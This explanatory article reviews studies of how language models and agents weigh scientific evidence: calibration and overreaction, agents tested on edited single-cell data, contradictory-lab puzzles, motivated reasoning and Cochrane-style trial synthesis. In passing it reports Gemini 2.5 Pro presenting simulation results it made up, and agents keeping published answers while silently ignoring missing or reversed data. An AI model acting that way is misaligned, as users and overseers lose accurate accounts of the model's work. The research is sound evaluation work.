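The researchers tried to improve calibration by instructing the models to start from a prior of 50%. Calibration improved modestly, but the models became worse at ranking the hypotheses. Platt scaling, a statistical correction, worked much better. It shifts and stretches a model's log-odds using two numbers, which the researchers fitted on half the questions in a field and applied to the other half. The last column of the table gives the results. Claude Opus 5 improved from 0.277 to 0.200 with almost no change in its ranking, so most of its deficit came from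 the scale of its probabilities. The correction requires similar hypotheses with known answers, which a scientist working with a new kind of experiment won't have.

### Whether the updates were the right size

A model can start from the wrong base rate and still respond correctly to each finding. To test this, Igoe and colleagues used a slope they call β to compare the size of a model's updates with the size the outcomes justified.

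Suppose a model starts at 50% in two groups of cases. In the first group, it moves to 91% after one finding, which is an update of 10 decibans. In the second, it hardly moves. If 72% of the hypotheses in the first group are true and 50% of those in the second, the odds are about 2.6 times as high in the first group, a difference of 4.1 decibans. The model moved 10 decibans when only 4.1 were justified, so β is 4.1/10 = 0.41, and the model should have gone to 72% instead of 91%.

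The full calculation sorts the updates into five groups by size and compares each group with the one nearest zero, always among cases with similar starting beliefs. If *x* is a group's average update relative to the comparison group, and *ψ* is the difference in the odds of truth, both in decibans, then

β = Σ*xψ* ÷ Σ*x*²

A β of 1 means that the model's updates are the right size on average. The model updates too much if β is below 1 and too little if it is above 1. The 50:50 mix can't produce a low β by itself, because it multiplies the odds in both groups by the same factor, which cancels out.

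β was below 1 for every model. It was lowest, at 0.13, for Qwen3 without reasoning, whose updates were about eight times too large. By that measure, a move from 50% to 91% should have stopped at 57%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fell between this and the highest value, 0.89, for the version of Ibis0 that answers without reasoning. That version's interval includes 1, so it may not overreact at all.

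Some of the apparent overreaction is noise. A model that answers in text generates its words partly at random, so it might answer 30% to a prompt once and 40% the next time. The calculation counts that difference as an update of 1.9 decibans, although no new evidence caused it. These spurious updates pull β towards zero. The classifier version of Ibis0 always returns the same number for the same prompt, and its β was still only 0.41, so overreaction is real in at least that model. It is unclear how much of the overreaction is real in GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, because the researchers took only one answer per prompt for this analysis.

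Large individual updates did not always produce a large net change. After 16 findings, Claude Opus 5 had moved an average of 1.4 decibans towards the truth, the least of any model and enough to raise a probability from 50% to 58%. Qwen3 without reasoning moved furthest, by 4.4 decibans, but had the worst Brier score. The distance a model moves is therefore a poor measure of how well it judges evidence.

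### Relevance, order and conflicting results

On average, the updates went in the right direction. Every model raised its estimate after supporting findings and lowered it after refuting ones, and most changed it little after inconclusive ones. (The genetic questions include no refuting findings, because the catalog seldom records failures.)

The models were worse at judging which findings were relevant. On the genetic questions, all of them gave too much weight to indirect evidence about the same variant. For a hypothesis such as that a variant in the gene GIPR lowers a blood-fat ratio, the biologists considered evidence that another variant in the gene affects the same trait more relevant than evidence that the same variant affects a different trait, such as type 2 diabetes. The models updated more on the second kind of evidence. On drug response, Claude Opus 5 gave too much weight to summaries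 of a drug's effect across all genes, which reveal little about any one gene.

The ranking may be wrong in some of these disagreements. It places drugs with the same mechanism near the top, while every model gave them less weight. In the belumosudil question, artesunate is labeled "same mechanism" only because it and belumosudil are both inhibitors, although the database lists different targets for them. A model is probably right to largely ignore such a finding.

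To test for order effects, the researchers placed one strong supporting finding first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten findings and kept the rest the same. The classifier's estimate was 1.0 deciban higher when the strong finding came first, enough to move an estimate from 50% to 56%. Claude Opus 5's estimate was 0.3 decibans lower, and GPT-5.6 Sol's showed no clear difference. These order effects were much smaller than those in the experiments with short factual passages.

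The researchers also paired a supporting finding with an invented one that reported an equal effect in the opposite direction. They gave each model the two findings separately and then together, and checked whether the update from both equaled the sum of the separate updates. The average gap was 7.5 decibans for Qwen3 without reasoning, 2.9 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 1.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The updates should add exactly only if the findings are independent, and a reader might reasonably doubt both findings when they contradict each other. But a gap of 7.5 decibans, which changes the odds almost sixfold, is hard to justify on these grounds.

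### Training on a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they actually hold. The Brier score, where lower is better, has this property. If a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true, answering 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while a more cautious 50% gives 0.25 and an overconfident 100% gives 0.30.

Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of Ibis0 from Qwen3 to estimate probabilities for the training hypotheses. One answers at once and another reasons in writing first. The researchers rewarded both with 1 minus the squared error. The third version, the classifier, outputs a single number instead of text, and they trained it with a different proper scoring rule.

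In the version that answers at once, training cut the calibration error roughly tenfold and raised β from 0.13 to 0.89. The classifier made the best forecasts but responded less well to individual findings, with a lower β than the other two versions and the largest order effect of any model in the study. Reasoning helped Qwen3 before training but slightly hurt it afterwards.

Ibis0 learned the 50:50 base rate in training, so comparing it with larger models needs some care. After rescaling, the Ibis0 version that answers immediately scores 0.192, slightly better than Claude Opus 5 at 0.200. The classifier is still clearly ahead at 0.171.

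It is also unclear how much knowledge of biology the task requires. For drug response, the researchers trained a simple statistical program on the numbers alone, without the names of genes, drugs or cell lines. In that field, the program scored 0.221 and the classifier scored 0.206. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.219 and 0.223 even after rescaling, so their knowledge of drugs and genes gave them no visible advantage over the program.

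Ibis0's skill did not carry over to new fields. The researchers trained classifiers on two fields and tested them on the third. The Brier score was 0.254 on drug response, 0.234 on gene dependency and 0.299 on genetic associations. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25, so the classifiers beat that baseline only on gene dependency. Between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration carried over, but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones did. Even the calibration result may be modest, because all three fields have the same base rate, and a model could keep averaging 50% in a new field without having learned anything general about evidence.

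Within a field, some of the classifier's success came from what it had learned in training rather than from the findings it read. On genetic associations, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before reading anything, and 16 findings added only 5 percentage points. On gene dependency, it began near 50% and gained 18 points. For 53% of the genetic test questions, the hidden result had appeared as evidence somewhere in the training data. Removing all such questions changed the overall Brier scores by at most 0.005, so plain memorization explains little. The researchers say the classifier started higher on genetic associations because people often inherit neighboring variants together, so an association learned for one variant is informative about the next.

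They also used Ibis0 to choose experiments. A procedure calculated which result should most reduce the classifier's uncertainty, and its first choice yielded 0.155 bits of information, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Among models given only a list of experiments, the best choice yielded 0.062 bits. This comparison favors Ibis0, because the same classifier was used to guide the procedure's choice and to measure the information gained. The procedure only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5 when judged by how much probability ended up on the correct answer.

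### Urns, coins and invented proteins

Igoe and colleagues report no scores for human biologists, but psychologists have studied how people update their beliefs since the 1960s, when Ward Edwards and his colleagues ran experiments with bags of poker chips. Suppose one bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is the reverse. An experimenter secretly picks a bag and draws 12 chips, returning each one before the next draw, and eight are red. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. Together, the eight red and four blue chips multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30, which makes the probability 97%. People typically said between 70% and 80%, an update of 4 to 6 decibans instead of the correct 15. Edwards called this underreaction conservatism.

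People can also err the other way. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed experiments in which subjects saw balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and guessed which cage it was. Some subjects relied too much on the prior and others too much on the sample, but people still won over 96% as often as a perfect Bayesian would. GPT-3.5 did 12% to 22% worse than people and often ignored the prior. GPT-4 used Bayes' rule but made algebraic mistakes, and GPT-4o did slightly better than people. These scores mostly reflect the choice of cage, which requires only that the estimated probability be on the right side of 50%, so in Edwards's example someone who answers 75% would pick the same bag as someone who answers 97%.

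*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) adapted the chip experiment to seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models saw up to 100 tosses of a biased coin and predicted the next one. An ideal observer with no initial view of the coin gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2). Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, as Edwards's subjects did, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. But the prompt asked for a prediction, and *BayesBench* took the probability of the word "heads" as the model's belief. If a coin has come up heads 75% of the time, the best single guess is always heads, so a large model that gave "heads" a probability near 100% may have been making its best guess rather than overreacting.

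The choice of question does affect the result. Li and colleagues, whose coin experiments showed that the weight models gave 64 tosses depended on their format, also compared two questions about the same coin. When they told a model the probability of heads and asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, no number of new tosses changed its answer. When they asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads, the model gave the stated probability only as much weight as 54 tosses. Placement also mattered, since Llama-3.1-8B ignored 16 new tosses when they continued the line of old ones but responded when they began a new line. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 counted the 64 tosses as about 64 whether they were summarized or listed in full, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full sequence.

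Some measures of Bayesian updating can't detect overreaction. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) proposes measuring the correlation between a model's actual updates and the ones its own probabilities imply, but a model whose updates were all eight times too large would get a perfect correlation of 1. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models judge a case over several rounds of argument. Large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian answer, but every model broke Bayes' rule in some way, even when prompted to follow it.

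Written reasoning fixes many of these errors when the problem supplies all the numbers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented eight classes of protein and six experiments, and told the models how probable each result was for each class. Without reasoning, every model gave the correct class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal observer did. With reasoning, Google's open-weight model Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal observer. A harder version of the problem required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but when it couldn't run code, it reported simulation results it had made up. When it could run Python, it also matched the ideal observer. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), all eight configurations with extended reasoning made clear use of additional evidence, but in the base condition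 only GPT-4.1 mini did.

Filbry and colleagues also found that models are much less consistent across separate conversations than within one. For example, a consistent model would never give a film a higher chance of scoring at least 95% with critics than of scoring at least 90%. In separate conversations, almost every model broke each such rule in more than half the cases. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in one case out of 30. EDB-Bio uses a new prompt for every estimate, so some of the erratic movement in the estimates may disappear when a model can see its previous answer.

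Seeing that answer would not give a model the numbers that were supplied for the invented proteins. It would still have to estimate, from what it knows of biology, how probable a 78% rise in lung cells would be if belumosudil lowered the same gene in bowel cells. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found a related weakness by varying how reliable and informative the evidence was. Models became more confident when true evidence supported a claim, as they should, but they departed from Bayesian standards with other kinds of evidence, and strong evidence could make them highly confident without making them accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 reasoned at length on EDB-Bio and still overreacted. Better arithmetic alone is unlikely to fix this, because the result also depends on how well the model estimates the strength of each finding as evidence.

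## Biological data that contradict expected biology

The models tested on EDB-Bio overreacted to new findings on questions that no textbook answers, such as the effect of belumosudil on SGMS2 in a bowel cancer cell line. The models in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* also overreacted, giving up most of their prior belief at the first step.

Data can also contradict well-established biology. Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested models on such data, then removed the models' reason to expect a particular answer without changing the evidence. If the answers change, prior knowledge must have influenced them.

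### Editing the data behind a question

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested agents, which are models that use tools over repeated steps. The agents wrote and ran code to analyze single-cell data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, and then answered a multiple-choice question.

The questions come from BAISBench, a test that Luo, Jia and colleagues (2025) describe in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*. They built it by having GPT-4o extract conclusions from 41 published studies and turn them into 193 questions. Each question comes with the study's data, and the published conclusion counts as the correct answer. Zhang and Li found only 22 questions that a single calculation on the data could settle. They dropped four because the data did not support the published conclusion,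 which left 18 questions from 13 studies.

For each question, they chose a reference statistic in advance to determine which answer the data support. For a question about where a gene is active, for example, the statistic is used to identify the cell type with the highest average activity. They then made three edited versions of the data.

| Version | Typical edit | Right response |
|---|---|---|
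| Null | Shuffle the cells and genes, rename the donors | Same answer |
| Withdrawn | Delete the gene in question, or remove the comparison group | Change the answer, or say that the data can't settle it |
| Reversed | Exchange the values of two genes, or move a gene's activity to another cell type | Switch to the answer the data now support |

Zhang and Li recalculated the statistic on every edited file, including the raw counts, and used a version only if it gave the intended result. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left in the header of a compressed file, so the researchers passed every version, including the original, through the same program to remove such clues. The agents had no web access and received the same prompt with every version.

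### The PECAM1 question

One question is which gene marker researchers used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the correct answer is PECAM1. The reference statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and in the original data it is highest for PECAM1. The withdrawn version has no PECAM1 measurements. The reversed version swaps the PECAM1 and PAX7 values in every cell, so PAX7 looks like the endothelial marker.

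All 16 runs answered PECAM1 on the original and null versions. On the other two they divided as follows. (Biomni is a scaffold, the software that runs an agent, and here it ran Claude Sonnet 5.)

| Runs | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (3) | PECAM1, with a statement that the data can't settle it | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (2) | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (1), GPT-5.6 Sol (3), Claude Opus 5.5 (3), Claude Sonnet 5 (3), Biomni (1) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

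After the deletion, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types, so a biologist could also choose PECAM1 by elimination, without measuring it. The question also asks what researchers used, and they did use PECAM1. An agent that keeps this answer is right about the study, but its answer no longer comes from the data it was asked to analyze.

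### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Zhang and Li combine the three responses into one measure:

evidence-grounded accuracy = the share of cases in which the agent is correct on the original data, *and* changes its answer or flags the missing evidence after withdrawal, *and* switches to the newly supported answer after reversal

On the PECAM1 question, ordinary accuracy is 16 out of 16, but evidence-grounded accuracy is 3 out of 16 because only the Haiku runs met all three conditions.

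Researchers can't calculate this measure from the original data alone. Zhang and Li prove this with two hypothetical agents that take identical steps on the original data and reach the same answer, though only one would change its answer if the data changed. A grader given only the original run has the same information about both agents, so it must give them the same score.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
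|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| Average of the Claude agents | 95% | 83% | 61% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The Claude agents answered 83% of the questions correctly from the question and a short background alone, so the data added only 12 percentage points. Null edits changed their answers no more often than repeating a run did. After withdrawal, only 35% of runs reported that the data couldn't settle the question, and 84% of those runs gave the old answer anyway. After reversal, 61% of runs followed the data and 30% kept the old answer. The rest chose a third option or gave no answer.

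Haiku was the least accurate agent on the original data but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead comes from cases where it changed its answer after data were withdrawn but didn't report that anything was missing, so it may have been guessing. Under a stricter measure that requires agents to report the missing data explicitly, every agent's score falls to between 17% and 28%. The estimates are rough because there were only 18 questions. For example, the 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 followed reversed data is 39% to 80%.

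Like other tests that count changed answers, this measure misses changes in confidence. The agents' average stated confidence fell from 90 out of 100 on the original data to 69 after withdrawal and 77 after reversal. After a reversal, agents said that the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer, compared with 84% of the runs that switched. So a reader who checked more than the chosen answer would often have had some warning that the data might not support it.

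### Replacing gene names with codes

An agent might fail to follow reversed data because it analyzes them badly, or because its prior beliefs conflict with them. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions that name genes and replaced each name with an arbitrary code, such as G21386, throughout the data, question, answer options and background. The reference statistic still supports the same answers. An agent can still calculate which gene is most specific to endothelial cells, without being able to recognize it as PECAM1 by name.

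| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents were now close to guessing without data but almost as accurate as before with it, so they could do the analysis all along. They followed reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 53% to 93% and GPT-5.6 Terra from 53% to 87%.

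One question remained easy without data because the models recognized the study from its background, but excluding that question makes little difference. Codes also remove other hints that names carry, so Zhang and Li call competition from prior knowledge an important explanation without ruling out others. One of their comparisons doesn't fit this explanation well. On the original 18 questions, agents followed reversed data in 62% of runs where they had known the answer without data and 57% of runs where they hadn't. If knowing the answer were the main obstacle, the first figure should be lower. But the two figures come from different questions, and the agents failed to answer only a few of them from memory, so the coded names are the better test.

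Codes helped less when the key evidence was missing. The share of credit that agents received for the old answer fell from 79% to 52%. The agents checked the three remaining coded genes, found that none fit, and chose the fourth because it was the one they couldn't find.

Hiding names can reduce accuracy much more when a model has less to analyze. *GenoMorph* (2026) replaced gene and molecule names in questions about genetic disease, and a version of Qwen3 that worked from text alone lost 39.66 percentage points of accuracy. Zhang and Li's agents lost only three points, presumably because they could calculate the answer from measurements.

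### Why the scores reward recall

Zhang and Li also tested the graders using AUROC, which here is the chance that a run following the reversed data scored higher than one that didn't. The benchmark's own scoring had an AUROC of 0.11, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

That result is nearly inevitable, because the grader compares each answer with the published conclusion, which the edited data no longer support. The low figure means that an agent can earn the same score by remembering a paper as by analyzing its data, and published papers are a large part of what models learn from. It doesn't mean that earlier scores were miscalculated, because in ordinary use the data are unedited and the answer key is usually right.

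Model judges could have done better, since they read a condensed record of the agent's work as well as its answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.12 as a judge and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.10. In one case, Zhang and Li removed the data for all cells from deeply decayed teeth and asked which gene is more active in those teeth. Three agents on different scaffolds each noted that those samples were missing but still answered VCAM1, the published result. The Opus judge, which had the answer key but no information about the edit, gave all three 7 out of 10.

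The researchers tried three repairs, each of which helps with a different problem.

| Repair | What improved | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Add the option "the provided data are insufficient" | Credit for the old answer after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%, with no loss of accuracy on the original data | Agents chose it in only 6% of runs on reversed data, where it would be wrong anyway |
| Tell judges that matching the key is not enough | The Opus judge rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and the GPT judge from 0.10 to 0.73 | Judges still gave some credit for answers without evidence |
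| Check whether an answer changes in step with the data | Agents get credit for responding to the data even if their estimate is inaccurate | It needs problems in which an edit has an exactly known effect |

The first repair suggests that some of the apparent recall came from the answer format. When Zhang and Li deleted the gene TMPRSS2, Sonnet 5 labeled its answer "a low-confidence extrapolation" and received full credit. When given the same data and the extra option, it declined to answer.

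The third repair comes from four problems in GeneBench-Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) explains that the benchmark's 129 problems use simulated data, so its builders know the true answers, and that a response passes only if it falls within a set tolerance. One problem asks how much the strength of certain contacts within DNA differs between cases and controls. Opus 5.5 estimated the difference as 1.87. When Zhang and Li swapped the cases and controls, it correctly reversed the sign and answered −1.87. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so it scored zero both times. It would also have scored zero if it had ignored the swap.

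Across the four problems, the Claude agents' answers changed in line with the data 53% of the time. Repeated runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time, so random variation could account for most of the failures. Four problems is a small sample, but the result fits the experiment with coded names, since simulated data have no published result for the agents to remember.

The 83% that Claude agents scored without data comes from Zhang and Li's 18 selected questions, so it should not be taken as a score for BAISBench as a whole. *HeurekaBench* (2026) also tested GPT-5 without data, and it correctly answered 53.37% of the BAISBench questions and 34.69% of that study's own questions, which the researchers had written to depend more on data. The gap between 83% and 53.37% could be due to the selection of questions or to GPT-5 being older than the models Zhang and Li tested.

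A benchmark can also be designed so that recalling known results barely helps. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) contains 52 tasks made from the records of real laboratories. The tested agent designs its own experiments, and a second agent returns results based on those records. Opus 5.5 could not state the original conclusion of any task from memory, and it passed none when it had no budget for experiments. Wan and Zhu then changed the true state of a laboratory without changing the notes that the agent received at the start. The agent's conclusion matched the new state in 8 of the 10 cases that could be judged. Each new state was based on a documented problem of the same kind, so it was probably about as believable as the original. A model must accept something far less likely when PECAM1 and PAX7 are exchanged.

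### Laboratories that contradict each other

Zhang and Li's agents had to notice a contradiction between data and background knowledge. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) studied models that read contradictory reports and had to decide which to trust.

The introduction to the task describes three laboratories, A, B and C, that repeated some of each other's experiments. A copying accident may have reversed all the results in a laboratory's records, so that increases appear as decreases. If two laboratories report the same direction for a shared experiment, either both sets of records are intact or both are reversed. If they report opposite directions, exactly one set is reversed.

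Suppose that A and B agree on one experiment, B and C agree on another, and A and C disagree on a third. Write *x* = 0 for intact records and *x* = 1 for reversed ones, and let ⊕ (called XOR, for "exclusive or") give 0 if two values match and 1 if they differ. The reports then imply:

*x*<sub>A</sub> ⊕ *x*<sub>B</sub> = 0,  *x*<sub>B</sub> ⊕ *x*<sub>C</sub> = 0,  *x*<sub>A</sub> ⊕ *x*<sub>C</sub> = 1

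These can't all be true, because if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. The best anyone can do is find the explanation that satisfies the most constraints. If we know that A's records are intact, four explanations are possible.

| Reversed records | A matches B | B matches C | A differs from C | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
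| B and C | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| B | No | No | No | 0 |

Three explanations tie, so Zeevi and colleagues used larger puzzles with a single best answer. Each puzzle has 12 laboratories and 24 constraints, which come from 22 shared experiments and from two of the laboratories, whose records are known to be intact or reversed. The best explanation satisfies 23 constraints, the second-best satisfies 22, and the other 4,094 satisfy at most 21.

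They then wrote the 22 experiments up as 44 short laboratory reports. To bring in biology without changing the puzzle, they reversed both reports of selected experiments. In one version, for example, two laboratories both report that poly(I:C), a synthetic imitation of viral RNA, raised the activity of the immune gene CXCL10, which is the usual effect. In the other version, both report that it lowered CXCL10 activity. The constraint is the same because the laboratories agree in both versions, but a reader who knows the usual effect will suspect that both reports of lowered activity are reversed. The researchers chose which experiments to reverse so that the runner-up fit expected biology in 15 to 21 more reports than the best-supported answer did. In the neutral version, the two answers differed by at most one report.

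The table shows how often each model found the best-supported answer in 48 puzzles.

| How the puzzle was presented | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Formal notation | 46 (96%) | 43 (90%) |
| Prose, with expected biology favoring the runner-up | 13 (27%) | 31 (65%) |
| Neutral prose | 38 (79%) | 37 (77%) |
| Prose favoring the runner-up, with a request to formalize it | 21 (44%) | 42 (88%) |
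| The same, with a sentence explaining that experiments were paired | 44 (92%) | 41 (85%) |

Claude Opus 5 could solve the puzzle, but it chose the runner-up in 34 of 48 cases when biology favored that answer. It did so in only one case when the prose was neutral. Claude Sonnet 5 was affected even more. It found the best-supported answer in none of the 48 cases when biology favored the runner-up, and in 33 when the prose was neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 65% to 77% with neutral prose, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

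Surprisingly, the added sentence in the last row raised Claude's success from 44% to 92%, even though it gives only the general design, that two laboratories independently performed each experiment, and doesn't identify the pairs or the answer. Claude may have relied on biology because it hadn't worked out which reports to compare, although it could usually find the pairs when biology didn't suggest another answer, since it solved 79% of the puzzles in neutral prose without this help. The researchers saw only final answers, so they can't say what Claude did when biology did suggest one.

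### When it is reasonable to distrust the data

When data contradict well-established biology, scientists often suspect the data first, which is good practice. If models are doing the same, these results may show sound judgement.

The defense is strong for the PECAM1 question. Suppose that one data file in 1,000 has two genes' values swapped, and that the chance of PAX7 really being the endothelial marker is one in a million. A swap is then 1,000 times more likely than PAX7 being the marker, so a reader should still answer PECAM1. This follows Turing's advice to allow for theories that nobody has suggested. Sonnet 5 did something similar with RHO, the gene for a light-sensitive protein in the rod cells of the eye. When the reversed data showed RHO to be far more active in cone cells, Sonnet concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered rods. It was right about the column,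 since Zhang and Li had moved the values.

The defense is also fairly strong in the laboratory puzzle, and Zeevi and colleagues do not claim that following the constraints is more scientifically correct. The task is to find out whose records are reversed, so an unexpected result is evidence of a reversal. The runner-up fits expected biology in at least 15 more reports, which is equivalent to about seven experiments. If the expected direction holds in nine experiments out of ten, each experiment multiplies the odds in the runner-up's favor by nine, and seven multiply them by almost five million. That easily outweighs one extra failed constraint. The main argument against the runner-up is that it fails two constraints, while the prompt allowed for only one inconsistent relation. Another is that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested the expected directions, and nobody had checked them independently. Claude's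 27% therefore measures how strongly expected biology influenced it, and does not imply a 73% error rate.

Keeping the old answer without explanation is harder to defend. In most of Zhang and Li's runs where an agent did this, it never mentioned a conflict. A scientist who thinks a file is corrupt should report it, because the next analysis may depend on the same file.

Zhang and Li also argue that agents followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often, in 67% of runs. Their results for individual questions are more favorable to the agents. Of the seven questions about proportions, the Claude agents followed the reversal every time on four and never on two, one of which has a second valid analysis. They kept the old answer in 19% of runs on these seven questions, compared with 36% on the eleven about genes. We would expect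 this pattern if the agents resisted more when the data were harder to believe. They did worst on two questions about how gene activity differs between groups of samples, where they followed only 17% of reversals. Such differences are much less certain than the marker for endothelial cells, so strong resistance to these reversals is hard to justify.

The final answer alone often doesn't show whether a model rejected surprising data after checking it or by reflex. In *scBench-Long*, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) swapped two labels in a tumor dataset, one for single cells and one for cells stuck together, and left the measurements unchanged. Many models changed the result back to fit the expected biology. An agent could do this after examining the cells and finding the labels wrong, or without examining them at all.

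A better test is whether agents apply the same standard to data that support their beliefs as to data that contradict them. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents 20,000 simulated health records in which an exposure caused throat cancer, and asked whether it did. The data were identical except for the exposure's label, which was alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or "exposure X". Three of the four agents consistently found harm from alcohol but not from the vaccine.

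Different priors could justify different conclusions, but not choosing a method by its result. The records included doctor visits and medication use after the exposure, which should not be adjusted for because the exposure may have caused them. In the first dataset, adjusting for them hid a real harm. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, made this mistake in 72% of vaccine runs and 40% of alcohol runs. Yang built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistake made it look harmful. There, GLM-5.2 made the mistake in 20% of alcohol runs and no vaccine runs. If the choice of method had depended only on the exposure, the mistake should not have gone from more common in vaccine runs to more common in alcohol runs.

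Instructions can have a similar effect. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that agents assigned opposing beliefs drew different and often opposite conclusions from the same data in biology and three other fields.

Clearer instructions about the analysis can help models reach the correct conclusion. On Yang's first dataset, GLM-5.2 correctly found harm from the vaccine in 12% of runs. This rose to 28% when Yang specified in the prompt that he wanted the total causal effect, and to 46% when he also stated that the visits and medication came after the exposure. For alcohol, it was 100% with all three prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same yes-or-no conclusions for every label without these extra instructions. Yang read its reasoning and found that it often applied one fixed rule of analysis, whether or not the results agreed with its beliefs.

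## Drawing conclusions from clinical trials

Doctors usually have to judge a treatment from several trials, which differ in size and quality and often disagree. In a systematic review, reviewers gather every eligible study of one question, judge how much to trust each, and combine the results by a fixed method. They also publish their reasons, so researchers can give a model the same trials and check whether it draws the same conclusion.

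### How a Cochrane review weighs trials

Cochrane, an international non-profit organization, publishes the best-known collection of systematic reviews. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, illustrate the method with a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines. Two trials compared the vaccine Shanchol with a placebo over two years. The risk ratio, which is the risk of cholera with the vaccine divided by the risk without it, was 0.24 in one trial and 0.55 in the other. The reviewers averaged the logarithms of the two ratios, giving each trial a weight:

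0.508 × (−1.43) + 0.492 × (−0.60) = −1.02, and *e*<sup>−1.02</sup> = 0.36

The combined estimate is therefore a 64% reduction in risk from the vaccine. The first trial's result was more precise, but the two trials have almost equal weight because the method allows for the vaccine working better in one place than in another. This also widens the 95% confidence interval, which runs from a 19% reduction to an 84% reduction. If the reviewers had assumed that both trials measured the same effect, the interval would have been about 62% to 73%. Both trials favored the vaccine, but their disagreement about the size of the effect made the combined result much less certain.

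Reviewers then use the GRADE framework to rate the certainty of each result as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating if the trials have serious flaws, if their results conflict or are imprecise, if they don't quite match the question, or if unfavorable results may have gone unpublished. They rate each outcome separately, so the evidence for Shanchol is moderate-certainty at two years but high-certainty at one year and at five. The rating also determines how reviewers word their conclusions. Under the convention that *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) uses for scoring, they state a high-certainty effect plainly, write "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low certainty, and call very low-certainty evidence "very uncertain".

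A GRADE rating serves the same purpose as the allowance for bias in the earlier drug example, but no formula converts a rating of "low" into a Bayes factor. Comparing a model with a Cochrane review can therefore show whether the model discounts weak evidence, but not whether it discounts it by the right amount.

### The same trials, different conclusions

Polzak and colleagues built a test called MedEvidence from 284 findings in 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and the model receives the studies the reviewers used. The model can also answer that the effect is uncertain or that the data are insufficient. The researchers kept a question only if the supplied text gave usable figures for studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis.

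Of 24 models tested in the spring of 2025, the best, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Models with extra training on medical text did no better than the general models they came from, and usually did worse. Accuracy fell as the evidence became less certain, and was lowest where the reviewers had called an effect uncertain, an answer the models tended not to give.

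One such question, which every model got wrong, was whether daily testing of pupils and staff exposed to COVID-19 led to more infections than isolating them at home for ten days. In the only trial, the rate of symptomatic infection with daily testing was 0.96 times the rate with isolation, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.22. The trial found no difference, but it did not rule one out, because the interval is compatible with a quarter fewer symptomatic infections or a fifth more. DeepSeek V3 answered that there was no difference, whereas the reviewers called the effect uncertain because the result was imprecise and many test results were missing.

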